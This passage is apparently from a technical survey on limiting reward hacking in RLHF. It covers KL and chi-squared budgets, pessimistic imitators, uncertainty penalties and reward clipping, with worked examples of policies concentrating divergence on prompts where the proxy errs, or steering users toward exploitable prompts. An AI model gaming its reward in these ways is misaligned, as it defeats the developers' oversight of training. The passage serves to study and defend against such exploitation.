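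An example with two prompts shows why the second factor is a supremum. Prompt A makes up 99% of the reward model's data and prompt B the other 1%. The proxy is exact except for one response to B, which it overrates by one point. The reference gives that response once in 10,000 times. The trained policy copies the reference on A and always gives the overrated response on B. Its KL is 9.2 nats on B but 0.09 nats on average. The mean squared error is $0.01\times 0.0001=10^{-6}$, so $\sqrt L=0.001$, and $C_{\text{pol}}$ is 100.

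| Share of prompt B in use | $C_{\text{prompt}}$ | Bound on average error | Actual average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, as in the data | 1 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 10% | 1.35 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| 100% | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With no change in the prompts, the bound is ten times the actual error, because it uses the policy's movement on B for every prompt. If users send only B, the bound is exact. Averaging the policy's movement over the original mix would give a coefficient of about 10 instead of 100. Multiplying that coefficient by $C_{\text{prompt}}$ would give 0.1 in the last row, a tenth of the true error.

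A KL cap does not limit $C_{\text{pol}}$, which averages squared probability ratios. On every prompt, $C_{\text{pol}}$ is at least $e^{K(x)/2}$, and it can be far larger. The heavy-tail construction that used only 0.02 nats has a $C_{\text{pol}}$ of 1,000, while best-of-16 has a $C_{\text{pol}}$ of at most 2.9 on any prompt.

Three conditions limit the use of this bound. It assumes rewards between 0 and 1, which rules out heavy tails and makes any bound above 1 trivial. The paper notes that $L$ depends on the true reward, which usually cannot be determined from preference labels. The supremum covers only prompts that could have appeared in the reward model's data, so the guarantee does not apply to new kinds of prompts.

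### When the policy influences its prompts

In a conversation, the prompt for each reply is everything written so far, including the policy's own earlier replies, so the distribution $\rho$ depends on the policy and no longer cancels in the KL between joint distributions. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, warn that when a model's outputs affect its later inputs, deployment may stop resembling training.

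Suppose the reference ends its first reply with a personal question 20% of the time. After such a question, 30% of users raise a subject on which the proxy is noisy ($\sigma_x=10$). Without one, 1% do. On all other subjects, $\sigma_x=1$. Under the reference, 6.8% of second replies are therefore about a noisy subject. A policy that always asks the question uses 1.6 nats on its first reply and raises that share to 30%. If it also uses 2 nats on every second reply, the average proxy error on second replies can reach 7.4 points. A calculation based on the reference's mix of conversations would give a maximum of 3.2.

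This policy respects a 2-nat cap in every context, and the worst-prompt bound of 20 points per reply still holds because it doesn't depend on the mix of prompts. A bound on the average has to allow for changes in that mix, as the pooled bound does. The pooled bound applies to later replies if the budget covers the KL of the whole conversation, which includes the KL used for steering because the users' own contribution to the log-ratio cancels. But a budget that resets with each conversation does not limit slower effects, such as a policy gradually attracting users whose prompts are easier to exploit.

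Another approach is to penalize changes in the situations a policy reaches. The usual penalty compares the trained and reference policies' choices in a given situation. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) instead penalizes the divergence between their *occupancy measures*, the distributions of situations and actions that each policy encounters over time. This divergence is estimated with a separate network trained to tell the two policies' experience apart. In traffic control, pandemic response, blood-sugar control and RLHF, this penalty gave higher true reward than the usual one. The paper's theorem gives a lower bound on the improvement in average true reward, but it does not guarantee an improvement in each situation.

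### What a sample of clean prompts can show

To use the worst-prompt bound, a developer has to know $\sigma_{\max}$, or more generally the worst log-moment function. Testing can't establish either, because an untested prompt can have a larger error than any tested one.

Testing can put an upper bound on the fraction of prompts that are bad. If that fraction is $p$, the chance that $n$ independently drawn prompts include no bad ones is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% shows that if a test finds no bad prompts, $p$ is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. At 99% confidence, the bound is about $4.6/n$. Drug-safety researchers call the 95% bound the *rule of three*, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that regulators require it when a trial has found no cases of a side effect.

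After 3,000 clean prompts, up to 0.1% of prompts could still be bad, which would be a million a day for a service that receives a billion prompts daily. The rule applies separately to subgroups. If only 30 of the 3,000 prompts are in Welsh, up to about 10% of Welsh prompts could be bad. The rule limits only how often bad prompts occur, so the error on each one could be any size.

Deciding whether one prompt is clean also requires sampling many responses to it. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*) gave 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B, answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave its single most likely response, but 74% of them at least once when it gave 10,000 random responses to each.

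They also found that the result for one prompt can be a poor guide to the results for similar prompts. When another model reworded each request in 25 ways without trying to defeat the safety training, the probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. One rewording that kept the request's meaning raised Llama-3.1-8B's estimated probability of explaining how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender from about 1 in 7 million to 1 in 700.

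Angell and colleagues need fewer responses per prompt because they sample from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and reweight the results. They can estimate probabilities near 1 in 10,000 from 500 responses, but this doesn't reduce the number of prompts needed. For conversations of several turns, the method would also need a model of how users reply.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate to prompts they have not tested. For each tested prompt, they estimate the probability $p$ of an unwanted behaviour and convert it to a score, $-\log(-\log p)$. Extreme value theory suggests that, for many distributions, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score is roughly linear in that score in the upper tail. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it. When they used 900 prompts to forecast misuse across 90,000,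 86% of their predictions for the worst prompt were within a factor of ten of the actual value.

The same method might forecast exploitable error, but it would not guarantee a bound on it. Across the misuse settings tested, it underestimated the worst prompt's risk 34% of the time. It also assumes that tested and future prompts come from the same distribution, the assumption a worst-prompt bound is meant to avoid.

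A developer who knows the score range can obtain a true worst-prompt guarantee without sampling. When the proxy and true rewards both lie between 0 and 1, the error lies between −1 and 1, and the ceiling for bounded errors is $\sqrt{2\kappa}$ on every prompt. This guarantee is useful only when the cap $\kappa$ is very small. Keeping the exploited error below 0.2 requires $\kappa=0.02$ nats. At that cap, a model that refuses a dangerous request 1% of the time could learn to refuse it at most 3.6% of the time.

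### Limits on a quantile or on the worst fraction

Some guarantees fall between the average and the supremum by allowing for a small share of bad prompts. A *quantile guarantee* requires the error to be at most $t$ on, say, 95% of prompts. A *worst-fraction guarantee* requires the mean error over the worst 5% to be at most $t$. Statisticians call this mean the conditional value at risk, or CVaR.

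The table applies both to the running example, with an average budget of 2 nats.

| Policy | Average error | 95th percentile | Mean of worst 5% | Worst prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most exploitative split, no cap | 2.82 | 1.42 | 29.5 | 142 |
| 2-nat cap on every prompt | 2.18 | 2.00 | 5.6 | 20 |

The uncapped policy looks better by the 95th percentile, because that measure does not reflect what happens on the rare 1% of prompts. A developer who selected policies by this measure would favour concentration as long as it affected fewer than 5% of prompts.

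The mean of the worst 5% does detect the problem, because every bad prompt counts towards it, but it still allows large errors on very rare prompts. With a limit of 5 points on the mean error of the worst 1% of prompts, one prompt in 10,000 could have an error of 500 points if the rest of that 1% had none.

A bound on the mean error over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of prompts also covers limited changes in the mix of prompts. This mean is the highest average error under any mix in which no prompt is more than $1/\alpha$ times as common as before. A bound for the worst 1% therefore also holds for the average error if no prompt becomes more than a hundred times as common. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, the guarantee approaches the worst-prompt bound.

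A quantile guarantee is the easiest to verify. If 299 fresh prompts all have an error below $t$, then at 95% confidence at least 99% of prompts do. For a worst-fraction guarantee, the developer also needs an upper limit $B$ on the error, because the prompts the sample missed could otherwise have any error. If 3,000 fresh prompts all have errors below $t$, then at the same confidence at most 0.1% of prompts have an error of $t$ or more, so the mean over the worst 1% is at most $0.9\,t+0.1\,B$.

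Several methods statistically control such quantities for language models. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives a method for controlling any risk measure that is a weighted average of quantiles of the loss, a class that includes both kinds of guarantee. The method calibrates an automatic scorer against human judgments. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes Prompt Risk Control, which uses upper bounds on the mean loss or CVaR to choose a developer's instructions to a model. It also describes RA-RLHF, which trains a policy to do better on the low-reward tail instead of on average.

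For proxy exploitation, the tail has to be defined by the proxy's error. An exploited response usually has a high proxy reward, so a method that concentrates on outcomes with low proxy reward would miss it. Calibration against human judgments of the responses is more relevant here because those judgments can reveal the error.

### An imitator as the reference policy

Even a strict KL limit for every prompt gives little protection if the reference policy makes the bad behaviour too likely. Cohen and colleagues prove this for a reference policy that is a *Bayesian imitator* $\xi$ of a trusted person. This imitator is the idealized predictor described earlier, which gives some weight to every computable model of that person.

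A worst-case KL limit applies to the largest KL over all possible sequences of observations, so a policy can't satisfy it just by keeping KL low on most prompts.

The theorem concerns an event that has never happened before and a policy $\pi^*$ that gets close to the highest achievable utility after that event. For each of its models of the person, the imitator also includes a copy that switches to $\pi^*$ after the event. The copy's program is longer by at most $\Delta$ bits, which encode the utility function, the event, a target level of utility, and a fixed amount of code for finding $\pi^*$ and switching to it. Until the event, the copy therefore keeps at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the original's weight. Summing over all models shows that the imitator gives every sequence of actions $a$ after the event a probability of at least $2^{-\Delta}\pi^*(a)$.

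Taking logarithms, with observations fixed at any values,

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\xi(a)}\ \le\ \Delta\log 2.$$

This holds for every sequence of actions and observations, so the KL is at most $\Delta\log 2$ nats even after maximizing over observations. A stricter divergence would not help much, since the policy's log-ratio on each individual response is also at most $\Delta\log 2$.

If nothing requires urgent action, the policy can copy the imitator exactly, using none of its KL budget, and depart from it when something new happens. More training data makes the simplest new event harder to describe, but Cohen and colleagues prove that its description length grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. One reason is that reaching a particular time step is itself a new event, and some very large numbers have short descriptions.

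The result assumes that the imitator is Solomonoff induction, an ideal method that no computer can run exactly. It also assumes that the agent can find a near-optimal policy and that near-optimal utility is bad for people. Cohen and colleagues consider the last assumption plausible when an agent can take control of its own reward. The length $\Delta$ must also be small compared with the budget. The least predictable part of $\Delta$ comes from the target level of utility, which the program encodes as a number that depends on the history so far. The target can be adjusted to make that number simple, perhaps at some loss of utility.

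The underlying problem can arise without Solomonoff induction. Suppose a trusted person never takes some action, an imitator gives it a 1% probability, and the policy copies the imitator. The KL from the policy to the imitator is zero, and the KL from the person to the imitator, which imitation training tries to minimize, is 0.01 nats. But the KL from the policy to the *person* is infinite, because the policy takes the action 1% of the time and the person never does.

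### A reference that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose using a *pessimistic* imitator as the reference, a design from the earlier paper by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda. The imitator ranks models of the trusted person by their current weight. It keeps each model whose weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of that model and all the models ranked above it. It then gives each action the lowest probability that any of the kept models gives it.

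Suppose two models remain. One gives actions A and B probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the other gives them 60% and 40%. The pessimistic imitator gives A 60% and B 10%, and with the remaining 30% probability it asks the person to choose.

If the true model $\mu$ of the person is in the set, the imitator $\nu_\alpha$ never gives an action a higher probability than $\mu$ does. Since a smaller denominator makes the log-ratio larger,

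$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\nu_\alpha)\ \ge\ \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\mu).$$

Any policy within the KL budget relative to the imitator is therefore also within it relative to the person. The policy can't take any action that the person would never take. The true model stays in the set forever with probability at least $1-\alpha/w$, where $w$ is its initial weight, so $\alpha$ has to be much smaller than $w$.

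Cohen, Hutter and Nanda test the imitator in a simulated travel agency, where it recommends restaurants to three demanding clients. A client leaves if the recommendations clearly stop matching their tastes. With about half a million possible models and $\alpha=10^{-14}$, the imitator asked for help with about 487 recommendations on average, roughly 4% of the total. No client left in any of the 20 runs.

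The proven limit on requests for help is much weaker. If $\theta_t$ is the probability of asking at step $t$ and $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of possible actions, the expected sum of $\theta_t^3$ over all time is at most

$$|\mathcal A|\,\alpha^{-3}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right).$$

For the travel agency, with equal initial weights, this is about $10^{50}$. It implies that requests eventually become rare, but gives no practical estimate of when.

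The guarantee also requires the true model to be among those the imitator considers, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda call infeasible in many contexts. Choosing $\alpha$ requires an estimate of the true model's initial weight, and they have no general method for making one. A smaller $\alpha$ makes the guarantee more reliable but keeps more models in the set, which leads to more disagreement and more requests.

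Requests to a person are difficult to avoid in a deployed system. In the example with actions A and B, a policy that always acts uses a KL of at least $\log(1/0.7)\approx 0.36$ nats per decision, or at least about 36 nats over 100 similar decisions. A policy with a smaller budget must sometimes leave the choice to a person.

No one has found a practical way to train a language model as a pessimistic imitator, so Cohen and colleagues could not test their proposal on one. An ensemble of models might approximate the set, but they are reluctant to rely on this where failures could be catastrophic without a strong argument that the ensemble includes every plausible account of the person. They also expect the constraint to limit how far a policy can surpass the people it imitates, because people might never take some of the best actions.

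## Tighter limits where the proxy is less reliable

Even with the same KL cap on every prompt, a policy can exploit more error where the proxy is noisier. A developer who wants to limit the error itself could pick a tolerable level of exploited error, $\varepsilon$, and allow each prompt only as much KL as it takes to reach that level. For Gaussian error, a policy with $K(x)$ nats can reach $\sigma_x\sqrt{2K(x)}$. Setting this equal to $\varepsilon$ gives

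$$K(x)=\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2\sigma_x^2}.$$

A prompt with ten times the error scale of another then gets a hundredth of the other prompt's KL, whereas under a common penalty it would get a hundred times as much as the other prompt.

If the allowances have to average $K$, then $\varepsilon^2=2K/\mathbb{E}_x[1/\sigma_x^2]$. In the running example the mean of $1/\sigma_x^2$ is 0.99, so a 2-nat budget gives $\varepsilon\approx 2.0$. The table also lists the penalty coefficient $\beta$ that would produce each split.

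| Rule | $K(x)$, ordinary | $K(x)$, rare | $\beta$, ordinary | $\beta$, rare | Error, ordinary | Error, rare | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common penalty | 1.0 | 100.5 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.42 | 142 | 2.82 |
| Equal KL | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.50 | 5.0 | 2.00 | 20 | 2.18 |
| Equal error | 2.02 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 50 | 2.01 | 2.01 | 2.01 |

No other split with the same average KL has a lower error on its worst prompt. Any other split gives some prompt more KL than this rule does, and the error on that prompt can then exceed $\varepsilon$.

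The tilt strength on each prompt is $\varepsilon/\sigma_x^2$, so the penalty coefficient is $\beta(x)=\sigma_x^2/\varepsilon$. If scores are pure error, a developer could get the same result with an ordinary penalty by dividing each prompt's scores by their variance. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which only makes the KL equal across prompts.

For other light-tailed errors, the allowance is the smallest KL at which a policy can reach $\varepsilon$. The single-prompt inequality gives it as

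$$K(x)=\sup_{\lambda>0}\big\{\lambda\varepsilon-\psi_x(\lambda)\big\}.$$

With exponential error and $\varepsilon=2$, the KL allowance is 0.90 nats at scale 1 and 0.06 nats at scale 5. With heavy-tailed error the allowance is zero, because a policy can reach any error with arbitrarily little KL.

The rule barely lets the policy change on noisy prompts. At 0.02 nats, a model that rarely refuses dangerous requests would still rarely refuse them. Whether the rule does better than a common penalty depends on where true quality varies. Suppose quality has a standard deviation of 1 on every prompt and is unrelated to error, and the policy tilts toward the proxy. The rule then raises average true reward by 1.41 points, compared with 1.16 under a common penalty, because it moves KL to prompts where the score is more informative. But if quality on the rare prompts has a standard deviation of 10 and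 their error scale is 1, the rule gives every prompt 2 nats and the gain is 1.60 points, compared with 2.30 under the common penalty.

### Penalizing only the least trustworthy samples

The image-generation experiment in *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to this rule in practice. In each batch, the method applies a KL penalty only to the roughly 10% of samples whose proxy reward looks least trustworthy. For each image, it computes the share of the batch that the image beats under the proxy, then subtracts the average share it beats under two other reward models. The penalty applies to images that the proxy ranks much higher than the other two models do.

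He and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on two proxies. One scores whether the image contains the requested text, and the other whether it shows the right objects in the right number and arrangement. HPSv3, a human preference model not used in training, gives an independent measure of quality.

| Training | Text score | HPSv3 after text training | Object score | HPSv3 after object training |
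|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 9.70 | 0.63 | 9.70 |
| No KL penalty | 0.92 | 8.32 | 0.94 | 6.91 |
| Penalty on every sample | 0.86 | 9.89 | 0.81 | 10.17 |
| GARDO without diversity bonus | 0.91 | 9.22 | 0.95 | 8.61 |
| GARDO | 0.92 | 9.75 | 0.95 | 9.27 |

The selective penalty allowed as much improvement on the proxy as no penalty, and it prevented most of the loss in independently measured quality. Penalizing every sample still gave the best HPSv3 scores, but the proxy improved more slowly. Part of GARDO's advantage comes from a separate bonus for varied images. GARDO also periodically resets the reference to the current policy, so it places no fixed limit on divergence from the original model.

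### Lowering the reward where it is uncertain

A developer could also leave the KL penalty alone and reduce the reward of doubtful responses. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive how large the reduction should be. They start from a reward model that gives a probability distribution $p(r\mid x,y)$ over the reward of each response instead of a single score. An imagined adversary may replace $p$ with a less favourable distribution $Q$, but pays $\beta$ points for every nat of KL between the two. The effective reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

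$$\tilde r(x,y)=\inf_{Q}\big\{\mathbb{E}_{Q}[r]+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p)\big\}=-\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{p}\big[\exp(-r/\beta)\big].$$

The proof is the one for the single-prompt bound, except that the adversary's best choice tilts $p$ toward low rewards, in proportion to $p(r)\exp(-r/\beta)$. If $p$ is Gaussian with mean $\mu(x,y)$ and standard deviation $v(x,y)$, the effective reward is

$$\tilde r(x,y)=\mu(x,y)-\frac{v(x,y)^2}{2\beta}.$$

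Developers already use several special cases of this formula with ensembles, which are sets of reward models trained separately on the same task. The formula approaches the ensemble's mean score as $\beta$ grows and the lowest score as $\beta$ falls to zero. If the scores are Gaussian, it equals the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

That approximation can be far too pessimistic when $\beta$ is small. Suppose eight of ten reward models score a response 5 and the other two score it 0. At $\beta=1$ the exact effective reward is 1.6 and the approximation gives 1.8. At $\beta=0.1$ the exact value is 0.16, but the approximation gives −18, far below any score in the ensemble. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the approximation as a default, because small ensembles give poor estimates of anything beyond the variance.

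Neither version alone produces the equal-error rule, because the variance $v(x,y)^2$ measures uncertainty about a single response, while $\sigma_x^2$ measures how much the error varies among responses to a prompt. If every response to a prompt is equally uncertain, the penalty subtracts the same amount from all of them, and the optimal policy does not change. In the running example, suppose $v=10$ for every response to a rare prompt. With $\beta=0.71$, each response would lose 70 points, and the policy would still use 100 nats on that prompt. The penalty helps only if the overrated responses are more uncertain than other responses to the same prompt.

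Such penalties can delay exploitation in experiments. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (*Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, 2025) trained a reward model to predict the mean and standard deviation of each response's reward. They measured uncertainty as the average overlap between that reward distribution and those of other responses, and subtracted ten times this measure from the reward. They then trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and had GPT-4o-mini compare its answers with GPT-4o's.

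| Reward used in training | Best win rate | Training step of best result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 49.1% | 640 |
| Mean of five models | 47.0% | 896 |
| Lowest of five models | 50.3% | 896 |
| Mean minus half the variance of five models | 47.8% | 896 |
| Overlap penalty | 54.7% | 960 |

The size of the penalty mattered. When Sun and colleagues made it five times as large, the policy failed to learn a stable strategy.

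*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) makes the reward model itself pessimistic. The method repeatedly selects high-scoring responses by best-of-64 sampling and trains the reward model to lower their scores relative to reference responses, while still training it to predict people's recorded preferences. An exploit therefore keeps its high score only if the preference data support it.

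They tested the result on summarization with a small Pythia model, using another language model to compare its summaries with human ones. Without a KL penalty, the policy trained on the ordinary reward diverged by 193 nats and won 7.2% of comparisons. The policy trained on the pessimistic reward diverged by 114 nats and won 40.8%. The ordinary reward with a KL penalty did about as well, winning 40.2% at 9 nats. Still, the pessimistic policy shows that a policy can diverge by more than 100 nats on average without its quality collapsing.

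Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, penalize responses whose internal representation in the reward model is far from those of reference responses, treating that distance as a sign that the reward is unreliable. They found that exploitative responses were outliers by this measure across four language models and 15 datasets, and proved that the penalty is equivalent to a pessimistic objective in the space of representations. The penalty would miss an exploit whose representation resembles those of ordinary responses.

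*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives responses less influence on each policy update when their reward scores are uncertain. In the paper's example, a user asks for a brief, practical tip. A long answer full of buzzwords scores 20 and a good short one scores 8. The mean of the four sampled answers is 9, so standard GRPO would push the policy away from the good answer. The paper's reward model predicts an interval for each score, and a wider interval indicates more uncertainty.

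### Limiting the chi-squared divergence

The Gaussian version of the equal-error rule can fail even when a developer knows $\sigma_x$ exactly. Suppose the proxy's only error on a prompt is to overrate one exploit by 10 points, and the reference produces that exploit once in a million responses. Then $\sigma_x$ is 0.01, and with $\varepsilon=2$ the Gaussian formula allows 20,000 nats. But the policy needs only 2.3 nats to use the exploit 20% of the time, which already gives an average error of 2 points.

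The chi-squared divergence, which gave the earlier error bound for best-of-$n$, avoids this problem. On a single prompt it is

$$\chi^2(x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}-1\right)^2\right].$$

Because the error averages zero under the reference, its mean under the policy equals the reference average of the error times the bracketed difference. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

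$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[e(x,y)]\ \le\ \sigma_x\sqrt{\chi^2(x)}.$$

The bound requires only a finite variance, so it covers power-law errors for which no KL limit works. The equal-error rule becomes $\chi^2(x)\le\varepsilon^2/\sigma_x^2$. For the one-in-a-million exploit, the limit is 40,000, which lets the policy use that exploit exactly 20% of the time.

Huang and colleagues, who analysed best-of-$n$ sampling, prove how well any method can do on a given prompt with a flawed proxy. Let $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}^2(x)$ be the proxy's mean squared error under the reference, which is a property of the proxy and not the tolerance $\varepsilon$. Let $C(x)$ be one plus the chi-squared divergence of some good policy from the reference. The *regret* is how far a method's true reward falls short of that policy's. In the worst case, no method can guarantee a regret below a quarter of

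$$\sqrt{C(x)\,\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}^2(x)}.$$

Best-of-$n$ does not reach this level in general. If rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, its regret is at most on the order of

$$R_{\max}\,\frac{C(x)\log(R_{\max}/\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}(x))}{n}+\sqrt{n\,\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}^2(x)}.$$

Drawing more samples makes it more likely that at least one response is good, which shrinks the first term. It also gives the proxy more chances to pick a bad response, which increases the second term.

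If $R_{\max}=1$, $C(x)=10$ and the root-mean-square error is 0.01, the best number of samples is about 100. This gives a regret near 0.2, compared with a theoretical optimum near 0.03. With 10,000 samples the regret bound rises to 1, the whole range of the reward. On a prompt with an error of 0.1, the best number of samples is only about 22. These figures ignore constants and logarithms.

Huang and colleagues propose an algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, that matches the optimum up to a constant factor. It approximates the policy that maximizes proxy reward minus $\beta$ times half the chi-squared divergence, which is

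$$\pi(y\mid x)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\max\left\{0,\ \frac{\hat r(x,y)-\tau(x)}{\beta}\right\}.$$

The algorithm draws $n$ responses from the reference and uses their scores to find the threshold $\tau(x)$ that makes the probabilities sum to one. It then goes through sampled responses, accepting each with a probability proportional to the bracketed factor, and returns the first one it accepts.

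The factor grows linearly with the score under the chi-squared penalty, but exponentially under a KL penalty. For the one-in-a-million exploit worth 10 points, a KL penalty with $\beta=0.6$ would raise its probability to about 95%, while the chi-squared penalty with the same coefficient would raise it to about 1 in 56,000. The chi-squared penalty restricts equally rare good responses in the same way.

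For a fixed $\beta$ and enough samples, the regret of InferenceTimePessimism is at most a constant times

$$\sqrt{C(x)\,\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}^2(x)}+\beta\,C(x)+\frac{\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}^2(x)}{\beta}.$$

The guarantee does not depend on the number of samples, so drawing more of them can't push performance below it. The best coefficient varies by prompt and is about $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}(x)/\sqrt{C(x)}$. With $C(x)=10$ and an error of 0.01, it is about 0.003. If a developer uses that value on a prompt with the same $C(x)$ but an error of 0.1, the last term of the guarantee becomes 3.2, which is too large for the guarantee to be useful when rewards cannot exceed 1. Using the best coefficient for that prompt reduces the term to 0.32.

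In tests with the small language model Phi-3-Mini and a budget of 8,192 samples, InferenceTimePessimism had the clearest advantage over best-of-$n$ when the reward model was weak. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, best-of-$n$ with the 1.4-billion-parameter OASST reward model lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to a single response, while InferenceTimePessimism raised it by 0.9%. With the strongest of the four reward models, best-of-$n$ raised accuracy by 13.1% and InferenceTimePessimism by 12.4%. Many of the other differences were not statistically significant, even though Huang and colleagues had chosen the best $\beta$ for their own method. They suspect that tasks with only right and wrong answers suit best-of-$n$ unusually well.

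A policy can still concentrate an average budget under a different divergence. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan et al., 2025) uses chi-squared regularization in training and averages it over prompts, as standard RLHF does with KL. Suppose 1% of prompts have an exploit that the reference policy produces 1% of the time. A policy that always produces the exploit on those prompts has a chi-squared divergence of 99 there, which adds only 0.99 to the average. A limit of 0.99 on every prompt would allow the exploit at most 11% of the time. As with KL, the way to split a small budget across prompts that exploits the proxy most is roughly in proportion to each prompt's error variance.

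### Clipping the reward

A much simpler measure is to cap the score. Suppose scores in the running example are pure error, and the developer clips each one at 5 points above the prompt's reference mean while keeping the common penalty at $\beta=0.71$. The policy hardly changes on ordinary prompts, because their scores rarely get that high. On rare prompts, about 31% of reference responses already reach the cap, and the policy gains nothing from more extreme ones. Its KL on those prompts falls from 100 nats to about 1, and the exploited error falls from 142 points to about 7.

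Clipping therefore restricts noisy prompts more than quiet ones without any estimate of $\sigma_x$. But it can't distinguish error from quality. If the rare prompts in the earlier example have a quality spread of 10 and an error scale of 1, the same ceiling reduces the rise in true reward there from 116 points to about 11.

Clipping leaves errors smaller than the ceiling unchanged. An exploit worth 5 points keeps all 5, and at $\beta=0.71$ the policy uses it most of the time if the reference produces it more than about once in 1,200 responses. Above the ceiling, an excellent answer and an exploit get the same score, so training doesn't favor the excellent one. Clipping also doesn't correct the error on a harmful response with an ordinary proxy score, since that error comes from a very low true reward.

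Best-of-$n$ can fail even when rewards are bounded. Huang and colleagues assume bounded rewards throughout and construct cases in which regret grows in proportion to $\sqrt n$, up to logarithmic factors.

### When the error estimate is wrong

Apart from a fixed ceiling on scores, all of these methods need some estimate of where the proxy is wrong. If a developer believes the error scale is $\hat\sigma_x$ when it is really $\sigma_x$, the equal-error rule allows $\varepsilon^2/(2\hat\sigma_x^2)$ nats, and the error the policy can reach is

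$$\varepsilon\,\frac{\sigma_x}{\hat\sigma_x}.$$

Overestimating the scale only makes training too cautious, but underestimating it gives the largest allowance to the prompts that should have the smallest. The table shows the running example when the estimate is right on ordinary prompts but may be wrong on rare ones, where the true scale is 10.

| Estimated scale on rare prompts | $K(x)$, ordinary | $K(x)$, rare | Error, ordinary | Error, rare |
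|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.02 | 0.02 | 2.01 | 2.01 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.00 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 100.5 | 1.42 | 142 |

With an estimate of 0.1, the rule meant to protect the rare prompts reproduces the most exploitative split exactly.

An ensemble can make this mistake if its members share a bias. Suppose they all overrate the same responses on rare prompts, with a common error of standard deviation 10, but differ from each other by only 0.1. An error estimate based on their disagreement would then have a scale of 0.1. Hahami and colleagues note earlier evidence that ensembles share failure modes. Sun and colleagues found that ensembles trained on general preference data gave almost the same uncertainty estimates for chat as for unfamiliar mathematics, legal questions, Chinese and Japanese. Their own model gave higher estimates for the unfamiliar material. But when they reversed more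 than half of the preference labels in its training data, its uncertainty fell as the share of reversed labels grew. They regard this as correct behaviour, since the labels had become more consistent, but such low uncertainty would do little to limit a policy trained on the model as it learned the wrong preferences.

A small ensemble can set the allowance too high even when its members share no bias. Hahami and colleagues calculate that a variance estimated from five members has a typical relative error of 71%. Because the allowance depends on the reciprocal of the variance, it would average twice its intended size if the five errors were independent and Gaussian. In one case in 20, it would be at least 5.6 times too large, and the exploited error would be at least 2.4 times the limit.

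Calibration on held-out data offers limited protection. Pan and colleagues prove that their prediction intervals contain the true reward with a chosen probability, but with a finite calibration set this holds only on average over prompts and responses. Intervals that are right 99% of the time could therefore be wrong on every rare prompt in the running example. A stronger theorem covers individual inputs, but only in the limit of infinite calibration data and only if the reward model learns the true distribution of rewards. Both results assume that new responses resemble the calibration data, but training moves the policy toward responses that score well, including any that the reward model confidently overrates.

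In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) derive a link between flatness and reward-model accuracy. They then steer training toward flat regions, where the gradient is small, instead of estimating error directly. In their experiments, this worked better than a KL penalty, and gradient size correlated with reward accuracy. This correlation could still fail to hold on a small share of prompts.

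A developer can limit the damage from a bad estimate by combining the equal-error rule with a cap:

$$K(x)\le\min\left\{\kappa,\ \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2\hat\sigma_x^2}\right\}.$$

This cap has the same effect as raising any estimate below $\varepsilon/\sqrt{2\kappa}$ to that value. With a 5-nat cap, an estimate of 0.1 on the rare prompts would allow an error of 32 points there instead of 142, and a correct estimate would still limit the error to 2 points.
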